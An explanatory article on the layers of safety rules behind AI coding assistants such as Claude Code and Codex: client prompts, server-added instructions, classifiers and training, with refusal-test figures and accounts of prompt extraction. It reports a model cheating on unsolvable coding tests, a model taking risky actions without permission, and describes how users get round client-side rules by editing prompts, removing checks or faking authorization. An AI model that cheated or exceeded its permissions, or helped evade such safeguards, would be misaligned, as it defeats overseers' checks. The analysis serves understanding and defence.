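# Server-side safety constraints that do not appear in an AI assistant's client prompts

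## Where a safety rule can sit between the user and the model

An AI coding assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, takes requests in ordinary language and reads, writes and runs code to carry them out. The user installs a client package, the software that gives access to the assistant from a terminal or an editor. The language model that produces the answers runs on the provider's servers, and the client package sends it each request over the network.

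The package contains instructions to the model, mostly in plain English, which the client sends with each request. A client-distributed prompt like this often includes safety rules, such as which security work the assistant may help with or when it must ask before running a command. Anyone with a copy can read these rules, and people do so to learn what the assistant may do, but they are not all the rules for either product. Both companies' documentation also describes server-side constraints, which are limits the provider applies after the request has left the user's machine. In addition, both companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and the prompt does not include a record of that training.

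### The path of a request

Suppose a developer asks for a script that tries a list of common passwords against the login page of their test server. The request is routine in security testing, and an attacker might word it the same way.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by an OpenAI engineer (Bolin, 2026), describes what happens next in Codex. The client first assembles structured data with three main parts. One holds the model's base instructions, which come with the client unless the user has named a replacement file in the settings. Another lists the tools, which are actions the model may request, such as running a shell command. The last holds the conversation, where Codex inserts, before the developer's sentence, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network connections a command may touch), any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the current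 folder and shell.

The client then sends all this to the provider's API (application programming interface), through which the provider's servers accept requests from other programs and return answers. The user cannot see what the server does next. It turns the data into the prompt the model receives, which opens with a system message, the tools and the client's instructions. The client supplies the tools and instructions, but the server supplies the content of the system message. Every item in the prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and the system role ranks above developer, user and assistant. A person could therefore read every file in the open-source Codex client without seeing the highest-ranked item in the prompt. The same client can also lead to different prompts, because users can point Codex at another company's server, which may build the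 prompt differently.

Text of this kind is a type of system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets out how the model should behave. TDWI's *System Prompts 101*, an introduction for general readers, describes a system prompt as text the model follows and a user's message as something it responds to. The client's maker or the provider may write the system prompt, or each may write a layer of it.

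The server may screen the prompt before the model receives it. If the prompt passes, the model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from the prompt and its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what it writes. The server sends the answer back in small pieces as the model produces it and may screen these too, and the client displays whatever passes. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* describes filters that can cut an answer off while it is still arriving.

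A coding assistant rarely finishes after one response. Often the model's output is a request to run a command or open a file. The client does so, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the server for another round. Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of these tool calls, so one question from the developer may pass through the provider's checks many times, each time with more material attached. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text that the developer never typed can therefore trigger a block. Even the client's own traffic is not fully readable, because Codex carries the model's earlier reasoning from round to round in encrypted form that only the server can decrypt.

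### Four places for a rule

A safety rule can sit at four points along this path.

| Place | Who can read it | Who can change it | How fast it can change | Whether it differs between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client prompt or client code | Anyone with the package, or with a record of its requests | The provider, through a new release; the user, in part, through settings | With the next update of the installed copy | Somewhat, through settings, company policy or subscription plan |
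| Server-added instruction | The provider | The provider | At once, even for a single request | It can |
| Server-side classifier or routing rule | The provider, apart from published summaries | The provider | At once, with no update on the user's machine | Yes, by the providers' own account |
| The model's training | Nobody, as text; the provider may publish its aims | The provider, by further training | With a new version of the model | Not for the same weights, though accounts may get different models |

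The client is the most open of these, even where the provider would prefer otherwise. The programmer Simon Willison noted in June 2025 that Anthropic had chosen not to publish Claude Code's prompts, but they leave the user's machine with every request, so a user who records the traffic can read them. Client code can also enforce rules independently of the model, such as the permission settings that make Claude Code ask before it edits a file. Changes to the client can be traced by version number. In its guide to how Claude Code works, Anthropic says that one change in the default permission mode came in version 2.1.283, and that the default had previously depended on the user's subscription plan.

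A server-added instruction is text that the provider inserts into the model's input on its own servers. For example, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), if the company's systems detect that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, they can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. This does not change the files on the user's disk.

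A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests or outputs for prohibited content and can trigger a block or a switch to another model. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude, and each one checks for a particular kind of harm while the main conversation continues. A routing rule determines what happens to a flagged request. It may send the request to a different, usually less capable model, which is called fallback.

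Enforcement can change within days. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun to block exploit-development work that had gone through only days before. One researcher, Tim Becker, got the same error each time he tried to resume several sessions. The error included the phrase "violative cyber content", which also appears in the API's explanation of a classifier block in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a later Anthropic guide (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). A change on the server is therefore a better explanation than a new line in Claude Code's package. The same month, a user of Cursor, another company's code editor, complained in the forum thread *Claude opus 4.7* of blocks under Anthropic's usage policy for edits as small as changing a value from true to false. This is one person's report and the cause is unknown, but a rule in Claude Code's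 package cannot cause a block in another company's client.

Classifier rules also vary with the customer. Anthropic says it considers a range of "account trust signals", and organizations with a legitimate need can apply for verification that loosens some of the limits. OpenAI had a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that users whose requests the company had rerouted to an older model could regain access by verifying their identity. As a result, two people using identical clients could send the same sentence and get answers from different models.

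Training is the hardest of the four to inspect because a model's weights are numbers, with no readable rule about passwords among them. A provider can instead publish a description of the behaviour it is aiming for, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. This long public document separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that production models do not yet fully match the text. The company usually writes it for a point up to three months ahead, training may lag behind, and training can also teach behaviour that nobody intended. The Model Spec also leaves out monitoring and policy enforcement, since it describes the model and not the whole product.

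Some rules don't fit into one row of the table. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. The code for the check is in the package, but the list is on the server. Users can turn the check off with a setting given in Anthropic's *Data usage*. Claude Code's auto mode is also a mixed case, because the client has a classifier review most of the assistant's actions and block the risky ones instead of asking the user. Other rules don't come from the provider. A company that buys the enterprise version can set up its own policy check on requests, and Claude Code then shows a denial as an "API Error", according to Anthropic's list of error messages. An employee who sees that error could easily misjudge who blocked the request.

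### Trained refusals and classifier blocks

Neither a trained refusal nor a server-side classifier block appears in the package, so the two are easy to confuse. To train refusals, the provider rewards some answers and discourages others, which changes the model's weights until it tends to decline certain requests. The model then generates a refusal by the same process as any other answer, with no separate component intercepting the request. A classifier block uses a second model that runs beside the first. If the second model's score crosses the provider's threshold, the server stops or reroutes the request, even if the main model would have complied.

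A trained refusal differs from a server-side constraint, even though the model's weights also sit on the provider's server. The provider applies a server-side constraint to a request as it passes through, and can switch it off for one customer without changing the model. A trained refusal is part of the model, so a copy of the weights on another machine would keep the tendency to refuse even with every filter removed.

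Providers combine safety training with safeguards outside the model. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also ran classifiers that sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic's September 2026 releases separate the model from its safeguards more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to general use. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that only certain US organizations can use it. If Mythos 5.1 reliably completes a task that Fable 5.1 declines, the difference must come from something other than the shared model.

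Developers who call the API directly get some help in telling a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. According to Anthropic, a classifier refusal arrives as a normal response with a special code, a failed check on the input or on copyright arrives as an error, and a refusal that the model wrote itself arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's guidance has not been entirely consistent. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both carry the special code, and that a further field names the classifier responsible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that this field can be empty when the refusal does not map to a named category. If the June account is correct, a program that relied on the code alone could mistake the model's own refusal for a classifier block.

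### One refusal, four possible causes

The developer with the password script might see only a polite sentence saying that the assistant cannot help with this request. The model may have been following an instruction in the client-distributed prompt to decline attacks on credentials (Claude Code's package has an instruction on security work). Or a classifier on the server may have misclassified the test as a real attack, and the model followed an instruction that the server then added.

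The classifier may also have stopped the request, so that the main model wrote nothing. The sentence would then come from the client, since Anthropic advises developers to write their own friendly message for such cases. Under a routing rule, a fallback model might have received the request and written the refusal itself. Or the main model may have declined because of its training, without any relevant instruction and without any classifier flagging the request.

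The wording of a message is weak evidence of which case applies. In three of the cases the main model writes the refusal, so an instruction from the package, an instruction from the server and a trained habit can all lead to the same sentence. More technical messages can also mislead. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that this error generally comes from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, though the wording sounds like a judgment that the content is dangerous.

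Reading the package is not enough to solve the problem of attribution, which is working out which layer caused the refusal. If the client-distributed prompt has no rule about passwords, the cause probably lies elsewhere, though a broader instruction in the same prompt could still have prompted the refusal. If the prompt does have such a rule, the model might have refused without it. The developer has observed the behaviour of the deployed service, meaning the model together with every prompt, filter, routing rule and account setting that shapes the answer, and the client package holds only some of those parts.

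## What the rules in a client package show

### How people get the text

Codex is easy to inspect because its client is open source. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, as a very large file of minified code, which lacks the original spacing and readable names. The instructions to the model are still legible in that file because the model has to receive them as ordinary English.

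The team behind Piebald, a tool for software developers, uses a script to extract these instructions from each new version and publishes them within minutes of its release. In April 2026 the team's repository covered version 2.1.114 and included a log of prompt changes across 157 versions. Extraction needs no access to Anthropic's systems and recovers text even for features that a user has never switched on.

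Another way is to run the program and record what it sends. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, did this for Claude Code versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.67, the latest at the time. He sent each version the word "hello" and saved the resulting request, which included the system prompt, the tool descriptions and whatever the client had added to his message. The conversation logs that Claude Code keeps on the user's disk would not have been enough, because they leave out the system prompt and the tools.

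At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed much more than the prompts. Version 2.1.88 of the package contained a source map, a file that links minified code back to the original. The Hacker News reported that it gave access to nearly 2,000 source files with more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The version is no longer on npm, but copies of the code spread widely.

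The leak revealed less about the prompts than its size suggests, since outsiders had been extracting them for months. It mainly made the surrounding code easier to follow. The Hacker News describes a mode for contributing to public projects, in which the prompt instructs the model to keep Anthropic's internal information out of its messages. It also describes a control that adds fake tool definitions to requests to spoil the data for competitors who try to copy the assistant's outputs, so a recorded request could list tools that do not exist.

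### One prompt from many pieces

These methods produce many separate strings rather than a single prompt file. Piebald counts more than 110 in Claude Code, and the client includes many of them only in certain environments or with certain settings. Some are parts of the main system prompt, and some describe tools. Others are system prompts for the agents that Claude Code starts for particular jobs, such as exploring a codebase or drawing up a plan, and for background tasks like summarizing a long conversation.

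Many of the strings have gaps that the client fills in when it runs, for example with tool names or a list of available agents. Zechner concluded that the only way to see the full prompt is to run Claude Code. But a recording of a session includes only the strings the client used in that session. For example, a recording of a greeting sent from a default installation would not include the instructions for learning mode, which took up 1,042 tokens in April 2026. Extraction gives every string but doesn't show which ones a particular user's model received. Working that out requires the version number and the settings as well as the text.

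The safety rules are spread across the package in the same way. In Piebald's list, the instruction on malicious requests is 98 tokens long, one on avoiding security flaws in new code is 67, and one on taking actions carefully is 590. The longest by far, at 6,624 tokens in two parts, is for a monitor for autonomous work. It instructs Claude to check an agent's actions against rules on what to block and allow. The agent itself works from a different prompt.

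Zechner's recordings show a smaller check of this kind. When the main model requested a shell command, Claude Code sent the command to Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, with instructions that were not in the main prompt. Haiku had to identify the opening part of the command, such as "git status", so that the client could compare it with the commands the user had already allowed. If another command seemed to be hidden inside, Haiku had to return a warning, and the client would ask the user for confirmation.

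### Claude Code's security instruction

The 98-token instruction deals more directly with misuse than any other part of the main prompt. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025) gives its wording, as recorded on December 9, 2025. The model may assist with authorized security testing, defensive work, education and capture-the-flag challenges (contests in breaking into purpose-built systems). It should refuse requests for destructive techniques, denial-of-service attacks (overloading a service until it fails), mass targeting, supply-chain compromise (planting malicious code in software that other people install) and evading detection for malicious purposes.

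The instruction separately covers tools that are useful to both defenders and attackers: software for controlling compromised machines, credential testing and exploit development. For these, the model needs "clear authorization context", such as a penetration test (an attack on a system with its owner's agreement), a capture-the-flag competition or security research.

The developer who wants a script to try common passwords on a test server is asking for credential testing, so under this instruction the answer depends on what the developer has told the model about permission. The instruction does not define how clear the context must be, and it gives the model no way to check whether the owner has really agreed to the test. Two developers with the same right to run the script could also get different answers if only one of them explained the situation.

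Two earlier wordings would probably have required the model to refuse a password-guessing script. Zechner's comparison shows that in version 1.0.0 the model had to refuse any code that might serve a malicious purpose, even if the user gave an educational reason. It also had to consider the file names and folder structure before starting, and refuse to work on a project that looked malicious. By version 1.0.67, in August 2025, the rule was to help with "defensive security tasks only", which included detection rules and explanations of vulnerabilities.

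The December wording was broader and added education to the list of permitted contexts. Piebald's one-line summary of the instruction in April 2026 lists the same contexts. By the end of 2025, a copy from that summer no longer matched the shipped rule, regardless of what was happening on the server.

### How much the text changes the model's answers

Anthropic's system cards, its reports on testing new models, describe a test in which the model receives security-related requests along with Claude Code's standard tools. For the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic used 49 malicious requests, such as requests to create malware or software for monitoring people without their consent, and 61 that were harmless or sensitive but permitted, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times.

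The comparison began without any safety text. It then added a system prompt with additional instructions and, at the same time, a reminder attached to the results of reading a file. The reminder told the model to examine whether the file was malicious. Anthropic repeated the comparison for Opus 4.6, where it identified the system prompt as Claude Code's.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, without the text | Malicious requests refused, with the text | Permitted requests completed, without the text | Permitted requests completed, with the text |
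|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 48.16% | 84.29% | 94.43% | 98.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |

Every model refused more of the malicious requests when it had the text. Opus 4.6 failed to refuse in about 82 of 490 runs without the text and in 2 with it. Opus 4.1 improved the most, but it still failed to refuse in about 77 runs with the text.

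All five models completed slightly more of the permitted work with the safety instruction than without it. This result is more surprising, since a safety instruction might be expected to make a model more cautious. The instruction probably helped because it describes authorized testing as legitimate, which gives the model a reason to assist, but the test was not designed to show this.

The testers added the system prompt and the file reminder at the same time, so the figures do not isolate the effect of either one. They are even weaker evidence of what the 98-token instruction does. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did well without the file reminder, with a refusal rate of 96.72% according to *Claude Code*, an online summary of its results. The set of requests is also fairly small, and Anthropic ran the tests on its own models.

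The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card has no such comparison. Anthropic ran 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests ten times each, always with Claude Code's system prompt. It used Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the public Fable 5, so that Fable 5's classifiers would not affect the results.

Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and completed 99.64% of the permitted ones. In the same table, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the malicious requests, Mythos Preview 95.41% and Sonnet 4.6 76.60%. A prompt that works well with one model can therefore fail to stop many malicious requests with another. These figures are not comparable with the earlier series from Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had since enlarged the malicious set and changed the model that grades the answers.

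In Anthropic's Claude Code tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that, without the additional safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 (released in September 2026) helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

### If the package does not forbid something

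The lack of a rule in the package against a request is not enough to conclude that the assistant will carry it out, because several other things also have to be true.

The reader needs all the text that applies. In a package with more than 110 strings, a search of only the main prompt can miss a rule in a tool description or in the instructions for a monitor. The copy may also be out of date or come from a session with different settings.

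The text must not contain a broader rule that covers the case. For example, Claude Code's security instruction does not mention wiping a stranger's hard disk, but its ban on "destructive techniques" plainly covers it. Deciding whether a general phrase covers a less obvious request takes judgement, and the reader may judge differently from the model.

The model must also be willing to do whatever its instructions don't forbid, and the tests are strong evidence that it isn't. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 150 malicious coding requests, with tools but no additional safeguards, and it refused 99.3% of them. Opus 4.5 had refused all of them. On the harder requests in the Claude Code test, Opus 4.6 refused 83.20% without the safety text. Those refusals presumably came from training.

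Finally, the package cannot show whether anything on the server intervenes. Zechner found that after Anthropic changed the wording on malicious code, Claude Code stopped refusing to edit his harmless low-level programs but still would not change a licence file from MIT to GPL, two common open-source licences. He guessed that the rule was on the server but did not test this. The refusal could also have come from the model's training, or from Anthropic's filter against reproducing existing material, since a licence is a standard document that the model would have to copy word for word.

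An explicit permission is better evidence than the absence of a rule. The line on authorized security testing is a good sign that Anthropic wants Claude Code to help with such work, even if a classifier misclassifies a particular request.

### If the package does forbid something

A rule in the client package does not necessarily prevent what it forbids, because it is only text sent to the model from a machine that belongs to the person the rule is meant to restrain.

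Users can also change the prompt. Piebald's team offers a tool that lets them rewrite individual pieces of it in their own copy of Claude Code. Rules in the client's code are not much better protected. Zechner removed a check meant to stop people from inspecting the program as it ran, and another that made outdated versions exit. Neither check had anything to do with misuse, but a safety check in the same place could have been removed the same way.

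A user can also bypass the client package, because Anthropic sells access to its models through an API. A program that calls the API directly sends whatever instructions its author chose, or none. Anthropic says in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat service, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. In an example from the Mythos 5 card, the model was asked for voter outreach scripts that would seem to come from local residents. Its reasoning included a note that this could be deceptive, but it wrote them anyway. The claude.ai system prompt mitigated the problem. These results concern the chat service's prompt, not Claude Code's, but they show that a model can handle harmful requests less well when a caller leaves out such instructions.

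The model may not follow the prompt even when nobody has altered it. With Claude Code's system prompt in place, Mythos 5 failed to refuse about 60 of 610 malicious runs, and Sonnet 4.6 more than 140. Instructions on other subjects have similar limits. One of Anthropic's tests uses coding problems with no honest solution, so the model must give up or cheat. According to *Claude Code*, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20% of the time when prompted not to.

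Another weakness of the authorization requirement is that the person who wants the tool also supplies the evidence. Someone with bad intentions can leave Anthropic's prompt unchanged and falsely claim to be running a penetration test. The model may detect that the story doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, but it can't check a contract or contact the system's owner.

How much this matters depends on whom a rule protects. The check for hidden shell commands protects the user, who has good reason to keep it. A rule against writing malware protects other people from the user, and the users most likely to break it have the most reason to remove it. Text in the client cannot enforce a rule against someone determined to get around it, but it can still guide the model for the many people who never alter the prompt, and the test results suggest that this guidance has a real effect.

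### Why providers use both

A rule on the server applies to everyone who reaches the model through it, whatever software they use. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5's classifiers cover both the company's own apps and programs that call the API. When a request is flagged, the apps switch to another model, while the API blocks the request by default. If Anthropic relied on text in Claude Code instead, the rule would not cover customers who use another client.

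Server rules are also quicker to change than rules in the client, though by less than it may seem. Anthropic releases new versions of Claude Code often, and when Zechner studied the client in 2025, it checked its version at start-up and exited if it was out of date. Anthropic could therefore retire an old prompt quickly for most users. But the check ran on the user's machine, so anyone who removed it, as Zechner did, could keep using the old prompt.

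Secrecy is another reason to keep a rule on the server. Anyone can study a shipped rule before trying to get around it. After the source-map release, the security company Straiker warned that attackers could examine how Claude Code condenses long conversations and write malicious text that would survive the process. A classifier on the server is harder to study because attackers have to send requests to find its limits, and the provider can watch those requests. The drawback is that honest users cannot read the rule either.

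Providers also want different rules for different customers, which is awkward to set up in a package anyone can download. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the split between Fable and Mythos for version 5.2 in November 2026.

Text in the prompt can do things that a filter cannot. It can give the model information it needs about the session, such as the available tools, the user's chosen mode and the type of shell on the machine. It can also change how the model does a task that nobody would want to block. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission. Better prompting partly fixed this in coding work, and the company changed Claude Code accordingly, but prompting did not help when the model was operating a graphical interface.

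Another reason to keep the text is that, in the system card tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a prompt that raised the refusal rate for malicious requests also coincided with fewer failures on permitted ones. A classifier that only blocks requests can block permitted ones or miss malicious ones, and it cannot help the model understand why a penetration tester is asking for an exploit. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic said it would use the system prompt and the file reminder in Claude Code, and that it also monitors for malicious coding and takes action against accounts where necessary.

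## Instructions added on the provider's servers

Text that a provider adds on its own servers does not appear in the client or in recordings of the client's traffic. It can include safety rules, but most of the examples outsiders have reported deal with other matters, such as the date and the length of answers.

### Where the added text goes

The model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each message begins and what role it has. Because the server builds this sequence, the provider can put its own text anywhere in it. In Codex, for instance, OpenAI's system message comes first.

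Added text can also appear in the middle of the model's input, next to the material it concerns. In *TO OPENAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that the company's file search tool adds messages describing files as the user's uploads, even when the developer supplied them. The developer also complains that a safety message about images leads the model to refuse legitimate image editing. Nobody at OpenAI confirms either claim in the thread.

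Text can also come at the end, close to where the model starts to write. Version 0.128.0 of Codex lets a user set a goal, and the client then adds a prompt at the end of a turn to keep the model working towards it, according to Willison's weblog collection *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. Users can read that prompt in the client. If OpenAI added the same words on its server without telling the user, that would be a silent intervention.

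### How the model ranks competing instructions

Added text matters most when it conflicts with what the client sent. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which instruction should win. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives five levels of authority:

| Level | Source of the instruction | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing, not even a system message from OpenAI |
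| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec, its policies or a system message | Root rules, or a system message from OpenAI |
| Developer | The API customer, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Root and system instructions |
| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Root, system and developer instructions |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |

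Files, web pages and the results of tool calls have no authority of their own. The model should collect every instruction that might apply and give each one the rank of the message that contains it. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction or have been replaced by a later message of the same rank.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, root and system instructions had equal authority until September 2025, when the company ranked root instructions above all others. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and its summary of that update lists no changes to this order.

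Suppose a client's instructions allow password testing on systems whose owner has agreed, but OpenAI adds a system message forbidding it for a particular account. The model should then refuse, and the account holder would see a refusal that contradicts the only instructions they can read. However, a system message cannot override root rules. In one Model Spec example, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" with no safety policies, and the model should still refuse a request that breaks a root rule.

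The model has to learn this ranking in training, because all the messages reach it as tokens in the same sequence and nothing in its design enforces the ranking. Broadly, trainers show it conversations in which instructions of different rank conflict and reward the answers that follow the higher-ranked one. The Model Spec does not give the exact training procedure, but it includes short examples of conflicts, often with one answer that complies and one that does not. OpenAI also publishes test scenarios for measuring how closely its models follow the document.

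A learned ranking can give uneven results. In the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer needed an agent to use February 6, 2026 as the current date so that a test would give the same result every time. GPT-5.2 used that date. GPT-5 mini output February 12, with an explanation that it was following the system message. The two models may have learned the ranking differently, or OpenAI may have given them different hidden text.

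### The hidden prompt in the GPT-5 API

A model called through the API can receive instructions that the developer did not write, though many developers assume otherwise. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, described a test of this on August 15, 2025. He asked GPT-5 for the current date without sending any instructions, and it answered correctly. Training cannot teach a model today's date, so something in its input must have supplied it. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French and got the correct date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

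Another user, Tommy Hughes, published what seemed to be the hidden text. It included the date, a statement that the model was working through an API, and a default level of detail of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which any request from the developer or the user would override. It also listed the model's output channels and contained an unexplained value, "Juice: 64".

Willison could not confirm this text but thought it was probably accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", an odd word from Hughes's version, the model answered that it was set to about 3 out of 10. His question included the word but not the number, so the matching number is some evidence that the text is accurate, though a model that tends to write briefly might also have guessed a low number.

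The opening post of *TO OPENAI* quotes a message with the same date and much of the same wording. In Hughes's version, a sentence about how software might handle the output breaks off halfway. The forum version completes that sentence and adds an instruction to avoid heavy formatting unless someone asks for it. The poster therefore probably didn't rely on Hughes's version alone, but the two may share an origin.

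None of these lines forbids a topic or a kind of work, but developers in the thread blamed them for faults. The date could be wrong for a customer in another time zone. The message also gave October 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends, and the poster said this made the model refuse newer facts that an application had supplied. Another developer had to write a special instruction to get blocks of code.

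Another complaint was about cost. Providers save work by storing the processed beginning of a prompt that many requests share, but a date near the start makes the stored copy useless each midnight, when the date changes. OpenAI itself advises developers to put the changing parts of a prompt at the end.

The text seems to have changed with later models. A reply in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quotes a longer version for GPT-5.2, with instructions to use a warm and direct tone and avoid emojis and stock phrases such as "Great question". The quoted version begins with an instruction to follow these defaults unless the user or developer explicitly overrides them. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI used its high-ranking position in the prompt to set preferences that it wanted developers to be able to override.

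Willison asked OpenAI for official documentation, writing that as an API user he wanted to know everything that went into the model. OpenAI has documented parts of the arrangement. In its guide to GPT-5.5, it advises developers to remove the current date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC. When it introduced GPT-5 to developers, OpenAI announced a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. That setting may control the number in the hidden text, but the announcement does not connect the two.

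OpenAI is more candid about the general practice in its Model Spec, where it writes that it may insert system messages to steer the model and that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. The company has acknowledged the practice and documented the date, but it does not appear to have published the full text that Willison asked for.

### Different products, different instructions

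OpenAI created the system level partly so that rules could vary with the product and with facts about the user, such as age. A product can consist mostly of instructions. ChatGPT's study mode, which guides a student through a problem instead of giving the answer, runs on system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers. An API customer who calls the same model does not get those instructions automatically.

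Codex's base instructions for GPT-5.5 tell the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant, as Willison recorded in April 2026. Someone who had used GPT-5.5 only in Codex might mistake the effect of this instruction for a trait of the model.

The same mistake is more serious when the instruction concerns safety. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. The company says updates to the claude.ai system prompt "largely dealt with" these issues, and that it is working on them in training for future models.

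The fix does not apply to programs that call Fable 5 through the API, so the weaker responses remain there unless Anthropic adds similar text for API customers. A company building a companion app or a student helpline on the API would need to write and test its own instructions for such conversations. It could not rely on a good experience with claude.ai or on Anthropic's test results with the claude.ai prompt in place.

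People sometimes tell a coding assistant that they are in distress. A fix written for the chat service may also not reach Claude Code users, because Claude Code has a different system prompt.

The repair is also easier to undo than one made through training, because a later edit to the claude.ai prompt could weaken it without changing the model's name or weights.

### Published prompts and their limits

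Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat service in an archive that goes back to Claude 3 in July 2024. Willison has turned the archive into dated files so that readers can compare versions, and he used them to write detailed notes on the changes between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Such a record can show changes to models already in use. In November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 telling Claude that it need not apologize to abusive users and could insist on respectful treatment. Without the archive, a user who noticed the firmer tone would have had trouble telling whether it came from a new instruction or a new version of the model.

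The archive covers only the chat service. It includes the standard prompts but not the instructions that Anthropic's systems can add to individual conversations.

OpenAI makes a narrower promise in its Model Spec, which commits it to being more open when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for instance through system messages. The promise applies to its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages API developers to be equally open with their users but does not require it, and it makes no matching promise to the developers themselves.

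xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, began publishing its prompts after an embarrassment. On May 14, 2025, Grok started to answer unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users had not installed anything or altered a setting. The change was on xAI's side, and it affected answers to people who had asked about something else entirely. xAI promised to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could follow every change.

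The published copy proved incomplete in July 2025, after Grok produced antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison first suspected the published prompt's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company then blamed other instructions, including one that Grok should not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Those words were not in the history of the published prompts.

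Willison attributed the gap to a manual process and urged xAI to update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would remove one source of error, but readers would still have to trust that xAI's servers used the text on GitHub. Anthropic's archive requires the same trust, though of the two companies, only xAI contradicted its own published record.

The software developer Ian Bicking argued that the prompt alone was not to blame, because a small change of wording could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the prompt set off the behaviour, he argued, xAI's approach to training had left the model open to it. If he is right, a complete public copy of the prompt would have shown what triggered the behaviour but not why Grok was so susceptible to it.

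### A model's account of its own prompt

When a provider does not publish a model's instructions, users often ask the model for them. The model responds by generating likely text, so its answer may reproduce the prompt correctly, mix it with material from training, or contain a plausible but false prompt. The model may also be trained to keep its prompt confidential, so a denial is weak evidence that no hidden text exists.

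In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, for its system prompt, and the model replied that it could not show it. The user then asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and the model answered yes. Willison at first reported this as a deliberate restriction, but he later added that a display fault might have hidden the text. The model may have answered yes only because the question was leading.

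When Willison asked for the study mode prompt in several ways, he got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. An invented prompt would probably vary between attempts. Agreement between separate accounts is stronger evidence, because one user's settings or earlier conversations cannot explain it.

Agreement can have other causes, though. If a leaked prompt was in the training data, the model might recite it to everyone, even after the provider had stopped using it. A model with web access might find a published prompt and present it as its own, which Willison considered possible with Grok 4 Heavy. Details the model could not have learned in training are therefore stronger evidence than familiar phrases. For example, the correct date in the GPT-5 API is strong evidence of added text, but the exact wording around it is less certain.

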